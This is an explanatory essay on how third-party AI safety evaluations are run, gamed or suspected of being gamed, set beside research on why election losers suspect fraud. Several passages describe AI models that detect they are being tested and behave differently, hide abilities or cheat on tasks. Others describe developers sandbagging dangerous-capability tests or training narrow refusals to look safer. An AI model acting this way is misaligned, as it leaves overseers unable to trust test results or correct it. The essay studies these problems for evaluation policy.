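# Perceived and actual gaming of third-party AI evaluations, and what makes the losing side accept a result

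## Who tests AI systems, what counts as gaming, and who loses from a result

A third-party evaluation is a test or review of an AI system by a body outside the developer's organization. Some only compare how well AI models write code or answer questions. Safety evaluations examine whether a system has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, whether it behaves unsafely, and whether its safeguards are adequate. The findings can delay a release or clear it, and anyone who dislikes them can easily claim that somebody rigged the test.

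Outside testing is partly a response to the weakness of self-testing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury of the organisation Humane Intelligence complained at an October 2024 workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Publishing everything would not fix this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details that matter for safety are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. So a few outsiders do the checking for everyone else, who must then decide whether to believe them.

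### From access to report

Most outside assessors work from public information and publicly available products. To see more, they need the developer's consent, usually in a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. They sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The best practice they found in January 2026 reached the lowest level. At the highest level, which nobody can yet reach, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions.

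Once evaluators have access to a model, they follow a fairly standard order of work. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide to this work for tests that software grades automatically. (The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union.) Evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They choose the tasks and draw up a protocol, which fixes the questions, their wording and the scoring. Then they try to draw out what the model can really do, a step called elicitation, because a badly worded prompt can make a model look much weaker than it is. After that they run the test, look for bugs and write up the result.

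Reviewing a whole company's practices is messier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, ran a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026 on the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw step-by-step reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement on redaction, the removal of material at a company's request or for security. It states that the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

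### Who does the testing, and under what rules

METR is one of a handful of specialist research groups that test AI systems. Government institutes also run tests, as do commercial firms such as the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

Federal testing arrangements in the United States are voluntary. In May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that by August officials had finished a wider framework for reviewing advanced models but had shown it only to participating companies. Officials may classify the benchmarking that determines which models the framework covers, and Fortune (2026) reported that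 the decision rests with the director of the National Security Agency. An outsider who suspected that such a test was unfair would be unable to examine it.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, they promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it.

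Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's Code of Practice for these models names four systemic risks that developers must assess, including loss of human control over AI. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

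The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with nearly the same access inside a company as an employee. Testers used to see mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. The argument became stronger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, the heads of several AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators.

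On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months and secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

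Some safety researchers thought OpenAI's embedded evaluation pilot fell well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and the investigations but said the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

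Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on what they find.

### Benchmarks, contamination, gaming and capture

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. For example, a benchmark might have 500 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level physics and score each model by the percentage it answers correctly.

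Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, by accident or design. Suppose a student posts the test's 500 questions and answers on a forum. If a developer collects the forum's text along with much of the rest of the web and trains its next model on it, that model may score higher than it would on new questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason.

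Gaming is any deliberate step that changes an evaluation result without changing the quality the evaluators set out to measure. A developer who finds a forum page containing the test questions and repeatedly trains a model on it is gaming the benchmark. If the developer's software collected the page unnoticed, the score may be just as wrong, but the developer did not game the benchmark. It is easy to confuse contamination with gaming. Finding the questions in the training data proves contamination, but showing intent requires further evidence, such as a message, a pattern of choices or a witness.

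Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's findings serve the interests of a party it depends on, through money, access, staff or shared outlook. For example, a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer might describe a serious flaw as minor when its contract is up for renewal. Capture can also happen without a deliberate decision. An evaluator who spent years working alongside the developer's engineers may find their explanations convincing.

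### Gamed, or believed to be

There are four cases, depending on whether somebody gamed an evaluation and whether people think somebody did. Each can go wrong in a different way.

| | People believe the result is honest | People believe somebody gamed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody gamed it** | The result can guide decisions, but it may still be mistaken, or nobody may act on it. | People discard a true warning or a true all-clear, and an honest evaluator loses standing. |
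| **Somebody gamed it** | A false result steers real decisions, and nobody goes looking for the error. | The suspicion is right, but the model's real abilities remain unknown until someone tests it again. |

A dangerous model can be released because its developer rigged a test without being caught, or because an honest evaluator found the danger but the developer persuaded everyone that the evaluator was biased. Evaluators therefore need to be trusted as well as honest, and a campaign against gaming could do as much harm as the gaming if it teaches the public to distrust every result.

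Belief also varies from person to person. The company ranked first may think the test fair while the company ranked fifth thinks it crooked, so the same evaluation can belong in both columns. Outsiders also cannot always tell which row an evaluation belongs in. An accusation that the available evidence can neither confirm nor refute is an unverifiable claim, and secrecy about models and test items makes such claims common.

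A test can be poor even when nobody cheats or suspects cheating. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They checked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole ability, and produced findings that would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the last point, a weakness that has nothing to do with dishonesty. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review is no guide to what current systems can do.

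### Which way a cheat would push the score

Developers are tempted to push up their scores on ordinary benchmarks because a high score in coding or mathematics helps sell a product. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models.

In a test for a dangerous ability, the incentive usually reverses. A low score may let the developer release the model earlier or spend less on safeguards, so a dishonest developer would want the model to underperform. This kind of gaming is hard to spot because weak elicitation produces the same low score whether it results from bad faith or a lack of time and skill.

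The most familiar accusation is that the model trained on the test, but in safety work that would often hurt the developer. Contamination tends to raise a score, and a higher score on a test of hacking ability makes the model look *more* dangerous. But if the score on a test of safeguards is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, a developer could train the model to refuse the requests on the list and little else, making it look safer than it is. The first step in weighing an accusation is therefore to work out whether a higher or lower score would have helped the accused.

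The model itself can also distort a result. Some models can tell, at least sometimes, that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research counts it among the main reasons why testing only the finished model is insufficient. A model might hide an ability or cheat on a task without anyone at the company wanting it to. The result would then be wrong, but the developer would not have committed fraud.

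### Who loses

The losing side of an evaluation is everyone whose interests or prior views the result goes against, so it varies with the finding.

The developer loses when evaluators find danger, and the sums at stake are very large. In September 2026, according to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A government that has staked its reputation on rapid AI progress may also see itself as losing.

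When evaluators find a model safe, people who want AI development to slow down or stop lose out, because the company gains an argument against them. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Few people with these views will read an evaluation report, but they are a sympathetic audience for a campaigner who calls a favorable result a whitewash.

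Rankings make losers of rivals: one company comes first and all the others have a reason to wonder how.

Developers tend to suspect an evaluator of alarmism when a result is bad for them, and campaigners to suspect it of being too compliant with developers when a result is reassuring. Critics have made both complaints about METR, objecting to its people's ties to the effective altruism movement and to the companies they examine.

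### Accuracy, trust and acceptance

A result is accurate if it matches what the system is really like. People trust it if they believe the evaluators were competent and honest. They accept it if they treat it as binding or at least informative, whether or not they like it. Legitimacy is the willingness of everyone affected, including the losing side, to accept the result.

A result can be accurate, trusted or acted on without being the other two. People can trust an inaccurate result for years. A developer may think a regulator's test is nonsense but comply to avoid a fine, or believe a finding and do nothing about it.

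The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies act on evaluation findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard by the companies' own published standards, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%).

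The 86% of warnings counted as having no response may include some that companies acted on, because the study counts a developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or fixed it without naming the evaluator, as not responding. But outsiders can't tell a silent fix from inaction, so neither gives the public any reason to think that the evaluation mattered. Governments did little more. The study documents some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and the action was binding in only one case.

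On this evidence, developers have seldom needed to accuse evaluators, because they could say nothing about unwelcome findings. A company that faces a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover has much more reason to attack the test.

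## Why people who lose an election suspect fraud, and why the suspicion lasts

Political scientists have spent decades studying why people on the losing side of an election doubt the count. An election produces a clear loser on a known date, so researchers can question the same voters before and after the result. AI evaluations are too new to have a comparable body of research.

After a vote, people whose side won trust the procedure more than people whose side lost. This winner-loser gap is one of the most consistent findings in research on elections. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson and four co-authors, used surveys from democracies around the world to argue that the losers' reaction matters most. Winners have little reason to object to an election, but a democracy is in trouble if the losers refuse to accept defeat.

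### Trust before and after the result

A gap in trust between winners and losers after an election doesn't by itself show that losing caused the suspicion, because the losers may have been suspicious all along. Daniller and Mutz (2019), in *The Dynamics of Electoral Integrity*, therefore followed the same Americans through the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016, starting with 10,472 people and keeping 2,471 in 2012 and 1,227 in 2016. Before and after each election, respondents answered three questions: whether elections are fair, whether elections make the government listen, and whether the best candidates win or just the ones with the most money. They averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1 and measured how each voter's score changed.

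| Election | Average change among those who backed the winner | Average change among those who backed a loser |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 (Obama) | +0.180 | −0.031 |
| 2012 (Obama) | +0.047 | −0.088 |
| 2016 (Trump) | +0.234 | −0.074 |

The gap in trust between winners and losers opened in all three elections, two won by Democrats and one by Republicans, so it can't be a fixed habit of one party. In 2008 and 2016 it opened mostly because the winners became more trusting. Peter Esaiasson's 2011 review of 38 national election studies, which Daniller and Mutz cite, found that winners usually grow more positive, while losers stay where they were or even improve a little.

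The exception was 2012, when losers' scores fell more than winners' scores rose. Daniller and Mutz attribute this to repeated defeat. Among 576 people whose candidate lost in both 2008 and 2012, the score fell by about 0.03 after the first loss and 0.10 after the second. Supporters can blame one defeat on a weak candidate or a bad campaign, but after two they start to blame the system, even though losing twice in a row is no more unusual than a coin landing tails twice in a row. However, all 576 had opposed Barack Obama, so the larger drop may have had more to do with losing to the same man again.

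People could also score low on these questions without suspecting fraud, for instance because they think money decides elections. *Contingent Confidence* (Joshua Clinton, 2025) asked directly about the count. Its surveys covered about 54,000 registered voters between mid-October and mid-December 2024, with roughly 2,000 interviews a day around the election. Clinton classed people as confident if they thought an accurate national count was very or extremely likely.

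The share of Republicans who were confident in the vote count rose by 31 percentage points, from about a quarter to more than half, as soon as news organisations projected that Donald Trump had won. The share of Democrats who were confident fell by 12 points, from about three-quarters. Election procedures had not changed between the two measurements. By mid-December the difference between the parties was too small to distinguish from chance. Confidence in the count in voters' own states moved in much the same way, although states run their elections differently.

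Most people did not change their minds. Clinton interviewed the same 6,000 voters before and after the election, and 58% of the Republicans and 73% of the Democrats gave the same verdict both times. The swing came from the rest, and voters who felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other were the most likely to change their verdict.

The roles reversed in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, the elections halfway through a president's term. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans felt excited or relieved about the result. For States United Democracy Center's *After the Midterms, More Americans Are Confident in Our Elections*, the polling firm YouGov surveyed the same 1,222 people just before and just after the vote. The share of Democrats who were confident that American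 elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. The Center has a stake in the subject because it works with state officials to protect elections, but its figures resemble Clinton's with the parties swapped.

### Distrust of other people's elections

Voters mostly trust the part of an election they can see. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, reports that 81% of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident that their own ballot was counted accurately, as were nearly all who voted for Democrats. In the same survey, 94% of voters thought the midterms were run well in their own community and 83% thought so of the country, according to *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026). The parties differed sharply over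 mail ballots nationwide. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Republican Voters Suspect Cheating in Midterms* also found that most Republican voters suspected cheating had affected the midterms. Evidently, many people believe that officials counted their own vote correctly but that somebody cheated elsewhere.

Tobin, Aronson and colleagues, in *Losing predicts perceptions that elections were decided by fraud*, tested how little information people need to suspect fraud. In December 2022 they showed each of 2,896 Americans the results of six real races for the House of Representatives, with the state and district, the candidates' names and parties, and the vote shares. Most respondents probably knew almost nothing else about the races, but they had to say whether each winner was the rightful winner or had won by fraud.

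Republicans were 13 to 22 percentage points more likely to cite fraud when their party's candidate had lost than when the candidate had narrowly won. Among Democrats the difference was only 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance. This gap between the parties is recent. Tobin and colleagues note that Democrats were the more suspicious party after their defeats in 2000 and 2004, and that the two parties trusted elections about equally on the eve of the 2020 vote. Trump's long campaign of fraud claims came between that point and these findings.

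It is unclear whether close races arouse more suspicion, although a small fraud could more easily reverse them. Tobin and colleagues found that Republicans blamed fraud more for the narrowest defeats than for the widest (22 points against 13), but the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made. They cite research by Persily and Stewart showing that in 2020 Republicans had the least confidence in the states that Trump lost most narrowly. Trump's allies also fought hardest over the result in those states, so the narrow margin may have mattered mainly because it attracted accusations.

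### What leaders say

Clinton acknowledges that surveys around an election can't separate the effect of losing from the effect of hearing one's leaders complain about the result. Experiments can separate the two because researchers choose at random who hears the complaint.

Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, ran such an experiment after the 2018 midterms, in which Republicans lost the House. While officials were still counting, Trump, Florida governor Rick Scott and the senators Lindsey Graham and Marco Rubio had alleged fraud without evidence. In December 2018 and January 2019 the researchers randomly assigned 4,283 Americans to read one of four sets of tweets:

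- tweets that had nothing to do with politics
- four tweets alleging voter fraud
- the same four tweets and four more like them
- the first four fraud tweets, plus four fact-checking tweets from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the New York Times

Everyone then answered seven questions about elections, such as whether officials had managed the count fairly, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for confidence in elections. They report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread. Four tweets alleging fraud lowered confidence by 0.147 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 44th percentile. Eight tweets lowered it by 0.168, not measurably more than four did.

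Republicans accounted for most of this effect. Eight tweets lowered Republicans' confidence by 0.27 standard deviations and Trump approvers' by 0.34, but did not measurably change Democrats'. Four tweets also had a significant effect only on Republicans, but the difference between the parties was too small for the experiment to confirm. Berlinski and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more.

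People who read the fact-checks along with the accusations still had less confidence than people who read neither, by 0.092 standard deviations. The drop without fact-checks was 0.147, but the difference could be chance. On two of the seven questions, whether everyone entitled to vote was able to and whether officials managed the count fairly, people who read the fact-checks were measurably more confident than those who read only the accusations. But Republicans' overall confidence fell almost as much with the fact-checks (0.176) as without them (0.184). All the corrections came from mainstream news organisations, and the researchers suggest that conservative outlets or Republican officials might have persuaded more Republicans. Later experiments tried other corrections and advance warnings.

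The tweets did not measurably change how much people valued living in a democracy, or whether they thought ballots were secure against tampering, which the tweets had not mentioned. So the accusations damaged trust in the specific things they attacked. We can't know from this experiment whether the effect lasted a week, because the researchers measured everything within a single survey.

Berlinski and colleagues used only Republican accusations, but Lyons and Workman (2022), in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans*, tested accusations from both parties. On 3 and 4 November 2021 they gave 2,111 Americans one of five mock news articles. In four of them, a politician pointed out that "roll-off", which happens when people vote in the main race but leave others on the ballot blank, had fallen in the state from 71,498 ballots in 2004 to 550 in 2020. In two of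 these articles, one with a Democratic politician and one with a Republican, the politician also accused the other party of programming voting machines to fill in the blanks. In the other two, the politician only drew attention to the strange figures. The fifth article was about cooking.

The explicit accusations were persuasive among people who shared the politician's party. On the researchers' scale, Democrats' average agreement that Republicans had rigged the machines rose from 1.90 to 2.59, and Republicans' agreement that Democrats were responsible for the drop rose from 3.26 to 3.51. People generally rejected accusations against their own party, but their confidence in elections still fell. Lyons and Workman suggest that such accusations may make people more cynical in general.

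People inclined to believe in conspiracies had less confidence in elections to begin with, but the accusations did not consistently affect them more than anyone else. A tendency to believe in conspiracies may therefore better explain who is already suspicious than who will be persuaded by a new accusation.

Claims of election fraud can sway supporters of both parties. On the day before the 2016 election and the morning of it, Bethany Albertson and Kimberly Guiler showed 1,000 adults a mock news story in which an expert said either that the election was secure, that Democrats were rigging it for Hillary Clinton, or that Russians were rigging it for Trump. *Allegations of fraud weakened voter confidence in the 2016 election* (Albertson, 2020) reports that people became more likely to expect fraud only if it would hurt their own party. Democrats who read about Russian rigging became less willing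 to accept the result but still thought it important for the loser to concede, while Republicans who read about Democratic rigging thought conceding mattered less.

Leaders' claims of fraud do not always lower their supporters' confidence in elections. Trump repeatedly claimed before the 2016 election that it was rigged, yet panel research cited by Berlinski and colleagues found no measurable change in his voters' confidence and an increase among Democrats. After Trump won, his supporters became more confident. Republicans' confidence also rose sharply after his 2024 win, despite months of warnings about fraud. Winning seems to affect supporters' confidence more than almost anything their leaders have told them.

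After a loss, leaders may have more influence. Clinton found that Democrats were twice as likely to trust the national count after losing in 2024 as Republicans were after losing in 2020. Kamala Harris conceded promptly in 2024, while Trump refused to concede in 2020. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2020 election took place during a pandemic, with far more voting by mail and a count that lasted days.

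### Expecting to win

One explanation for the winner-loser gap is that losing hurts, and losers find it more comfortable to think that the other side cheated than that most people disagree with them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Clinton favours this explanation because the voters most attached to their party changed their minds the most.

But people could become suspicious after a defeat without any wishful thinking, simply because they expected to win. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that her candidate has more real support. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the other side will cheat, and that if it does, it will certainly win. Then officials declare the other side the winner. There are two ways this could have happened:

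- The other side cheated. Ann gave this a probability of 10%.
- The other side didn't cheat and really had more votes. Ann gave this a probability of 90% × 10% = 9%.

Ann now puts the chance that the other side cheated at 10 out of 19, or about 53%. Bob was just as suspicious beforehand but thought the race was a toss-up, so he gave an honest defeat a probability of 90% × 50% = 45%. His suspicion rises only to 10 out of 55, or about 18%. Ann and Bob saw the same result, and both reasoned correctly from their earlier beliefs. If Ann's candidate had won, she would have concluded that nobody had cheated, much as many Republicans did in 2024.

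Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager tested this idea on 1,642 Americans while officials were still counting the 2020 vote (*A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*, 2023). They asked how likely fraud would seem if one candidate won and if the other did. Belief in fraud rose when people imagined their candidate losing and fell when they imagined a win, and stronger partisans shifted more. A model in which people reason like Ann and Bob fitted the answers better than models of wishful thinking.

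Observers can't easily tell these explanations apart, because the people who most want to win are often the most certain that they will. Clinton's survey offers only weak evidence about where that certainty comes from. Republicans who had seen several Trump signs in their area gained slightly more confidence than others after the election, but those who said they usually vote for winners did not.

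If Ann has reasoned her way to suspicion, debunking one story about fraud leaves most of her reasoning intact, because she still believes that her candidate had more support. Changing her mind might require evidence that her side was less popular than she thought.

### Strange numbers

In the Lyons and Workman experiment, the strange roll-off figures did not measurably change readers' views unless a politician added an accusation. The researchers are cautious about this result because readers may have missed such a subtle hint. Still, it fits what happened after the 2020 election, when Trump's supporters searched the results for anomalies and presented them as proof of fraud.

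Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021) examined the most prominent of these statistical arguments in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*. Each argument was that some feature of the result would have been very unlikely in an honest election, so the election was dishonest. They found that each supposed anomaly either hadn't happened or wasn't unusual.

Trump led in Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in the early hours after election night in 2020, and Joe Biden then overtook him. In a lawsuit that Texas brought before the Supreme Court, an economist calculated that the chance of this happening was less than one in a quadrillion. The calculation wrongly assumed that ballots counted late came from the same mix of voters as ballots counted early. Many of the late ballots had come by post, and Democrats voted by post much more than Republicans that year, partly because Trump had spent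 months attacking the practice. The calculation therefore showed only that early and late voters were different, which was already known.

Some people also suspected fraud because Trump lost the 2020 election despite winning 18 of the 19 "bellwether" counties, which had backed the winner of every presidential election since 1980. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, so some will have a perfect record by luck, or because their voters happened to resemble the country's for a while. Neither guarantees that they will back the next winner.

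In a third argument, the economist John Lott compared neighbouring precincts on either side of a county border and argued that absentee votes in Fulton County, Georgia, were suspicious. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer found that his result depended on an arbitrary choice of which county in each pair came first in the calculation, and that the evidence of fraud disappeared when they reversed the order.

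Experienced observers can make similar mistakes. In Bolivia's 2019 election, late-counted votes gave President Evo Morales just enough of a lead to avoid a second round. The Organization of American States questioned the late surge, protests spread, and Morales left office. *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) showed that most of the shift occurred because rural areas and some regions both reported late and favoured Morales. The apparent jump near the end resulted from errors in the earlier analysis. The paper does not settle the observers' other complaints, which included problems with computer servers and tally sheets.

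All of these arguments lacked a sound account of what an honest election would have looked like. Without one, nobody can tell whether a number is strange. Suspicious people can also choose their anomalies after seeing the results, and a long list of weak anomalies can feel like strong evidence even if each has an innocent explanation.

### How long the suspicion lasts

Many effects of winning and losing lasted longer than the few months Daniller and Mutz expected. People who backed Obama in 2008 still had about a third of their extra trust four years later. Those who voted against him in 2008 had recovered completely by 2012, but their distrust after the 2012 defeat did not fade. The average score of that year's losers fell from 0.49 to 0.40 after the election and to 0.36 by October 2016, the lowest point in the panel.

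By October 2016 Trump was telling his supporters that the election was rigged, which may explain some of the further decline. The panel also lost many members over the years, and its three questions measure trust only roughly. But a mood that passed within a few weeks could not have produced these figures.

Republican distrust after 2020 also lasted for years. As late as October 2024, only about a quarter of Republicans expected an accurate national count. Much of that distrust then disappeared overnight. By contrast, Democrats' confidence in an accurate count fell from 75% before the 2022 midterms to 55% before the 2026 midterms (Swenson and Sanders, 2026, *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'*). After Democrats won a few weeks later, States United Democracy Center found that their trust in elections had returned to its level before the 2024 presidential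 election.

So suspicion can last for years and still fade after a single win, though it seldom disappears entirely. After the 2024 election, whose result hardly anyone disputed, almost 40% of both Republicans and Democrats lacked confidence in the national count. People who believe in fraud can also explain a win without giving up that belief. Republican campaigners in 2024 urged supporters to make Trump's win "too big to rig", which implied that a win would show how many people had voted for him, not that the count was honest. Clinton found that confidence rose least after the election among the Republicans who posted online most often, and suggests that they may have thought Trump won despite a crooked count.

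Suspicion of election fraud is hard to disprove. If investigators find no fraud, a believer can conclude that the culprits hid it well or that the investigators were involved. Most voters cannot check a count themselves, and few will read a long technical report that rejects a claim they heard in a single sentence.

Polls may exaggerate how firmly people hold these beliefs. Two YouGov polls in October 2026 gave quite different impressions. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) found that two-thirds of Republicans expected enough fraud to decide who controlled Congress. But Raderstorf and Kaplan (2026), in *Donald Trump's midterm deception campaign is failing*, estimated that about one in five voters hold election-denying beliefs and concluded that Trump had failed to persuade even a plurality of Republicans that the election would be fraudulent.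 Their newsletter opposes Trump's efforts, and the wording of the questions probably matters too. Some people may also tell pollsters that the other side cheated to show support for their own. Berlinski and colleagues suggest testing sincerity by asking people to do something costly, such as pay higher taxes to make elections more secure.

### When the suspicion is right

A loser who alleges fraud may be biased and still be correct. Tobin and colleagues note that repeated research has found fraud to be extremely rare in American elections and unlikely to affect results. Most accusations there are therefore wrong. But in 2018 an operative working for the Republican candidate in North Carolina's ninth congressional district ran an illegal operation to collect absentee ballots. The state's election board refused to certify the result and ordered a new election.

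Real problems do influence what people believe. Voters are more likely to consider elections fair in American states where officials run them well, but their party and whether they belong to a minority matter more. Voters are no more confident in states that require them to show identification, although supporters often promote these laws as a way to restore trust.

Some of the Democrats' loss of trust before the 2026 midterms also had a basis in events. Trump had tried to expand federal authority over elections through executive orders and lawsuits, so far without success, and had signalled that federal prosecutors should look for fraud. One Illinois Democrat told Swenson and Sanders that he feared Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots. His fear probably came partly from losing in 2024, but it also concerned things the president was openly attempting, and a poll can't separate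 these two sources of distrust.

In countries where governments regularly interfere with elections, distrust is often reasonable. *Where are the sore losers?* (Kerr, Kroenke and Wahman, 2024) examines trust in Zambia's 2021 election, which the president lost under what political scientists call competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections are real but those in power tilt them in their own favour. Opposition supporters had good reasons to distrust Zambian elections before 2021, and their side's victory did not invalidate those reasons.

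Losing candidates have a strong motive to complain, but evidence can support their complaints, as it did in Malawi. Officials declared President Peter Mutharika the winner of the May 2019 election, and the losing candidates challenged the result in court. In February 2020 the judges annulled it because of widespread irregularities, including the use of correction fluid on the forms that recorded the votes. The opposition candidate Lazarus Chakwera won the new election that June.

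For Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, Enikolopov and colleagues helped place independent observers at 156 randomly chosen polling stations out of Moscow's 3,164 (*Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections*, 2013). Without fraud, the ruling party should have done about equally well at stations with and without observers. Its official share was about 47% across the city but roughly 11 percentage points lower where observers were present. Opposition supporters had suspected fraud from the start, as losers often do, and the researchers could show that they were right and estimate how many votes were false.

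## How suspicion weakens a safety evaluation that was honest

The opposition supporters in Moscow were right to suspect fraud, but people can be just as suspicious of an honest evaluator. They then learn less from an accurate result than they would if they trusted the evaluator. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much less.

### What a doubt costs

Suppose an evaluator clears 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A safe model is then nine times as likely to be cleared as a dangerous one, so a reader who learns that a model was cleared should multiply their odds that it is safe by 9. If they had thought it equally likely to be safe or dangerous, their odds should now be 9 to 1, or 90%.

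Now suppose the reader thinks there is some chance, r, that the evaluator is captured and would call any model safe. There are two ways for a model to get a "safe" verdict:

- The evaluator is captured. This has probability r, whatever the model is like.
- The evaluator is honest and the test comes out "safe". This has probability 0.9 × (1 − r) for a safe model and 0.1 × (1 − r) for a dangerous one.

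The verdict therefore multiplies the odds of safety by (0.9 × (1 − r) + r) ÷ (0.1 × (1 − r) + r).

| Reader's suspicion (r) | A "safe" verdict multiplies the odds of safety by | Confidence that the model is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |

Even a 5% suspicion that the evaluator is captured reduces the factor by almost a third. The formula doesn't account for whether the evaluator really is captured, so an honest evaluator loses as much as a dishonest one.

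A "dangerous" verdict still multiplies the odds of danger by 9, because an evaluator who calls every model safe would never issue one. People who suspect an evaluator of leniency should therefore discount its "safe" verdicts but give full weight to its "dangerous" ones. If they suspect instead that the evaluator calls every model dangerous, the factor for a "dangerous" verdict falls to 3.3 or 1.7, while a "safe" verdict keeps its factor of 9. Some evaluators, such as METR, face both suspicions. A reader who sees a 20% chance that each suspicion is correct should give either verdict a factor of only about 2.8.

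Better tests can't fully make up for this, because no test can multiply the odds by more than 1 ÷ r. With r at 0.2, even a test that never made a mistake would multiply them by only 5, while the imperfect test would multiply them by 9 if nobody suspected the evaluator. So an evaluator with a decent test may gain more from proving its honesty than from improving the test.

Repeating the test does not help much either. If the same evaluator clears the model again in a second, independent test, the combined factor rises only from 3.3 to 4.1, because a captured evaluator would have cleared it both times. A "safe" verdict from a different evaluator would raise the factor to about 10.8, even if the reader is just as suspicious of that evaluator, as long as the two suspicions are unrelated. They are probably related if the same company pays both evaluators.

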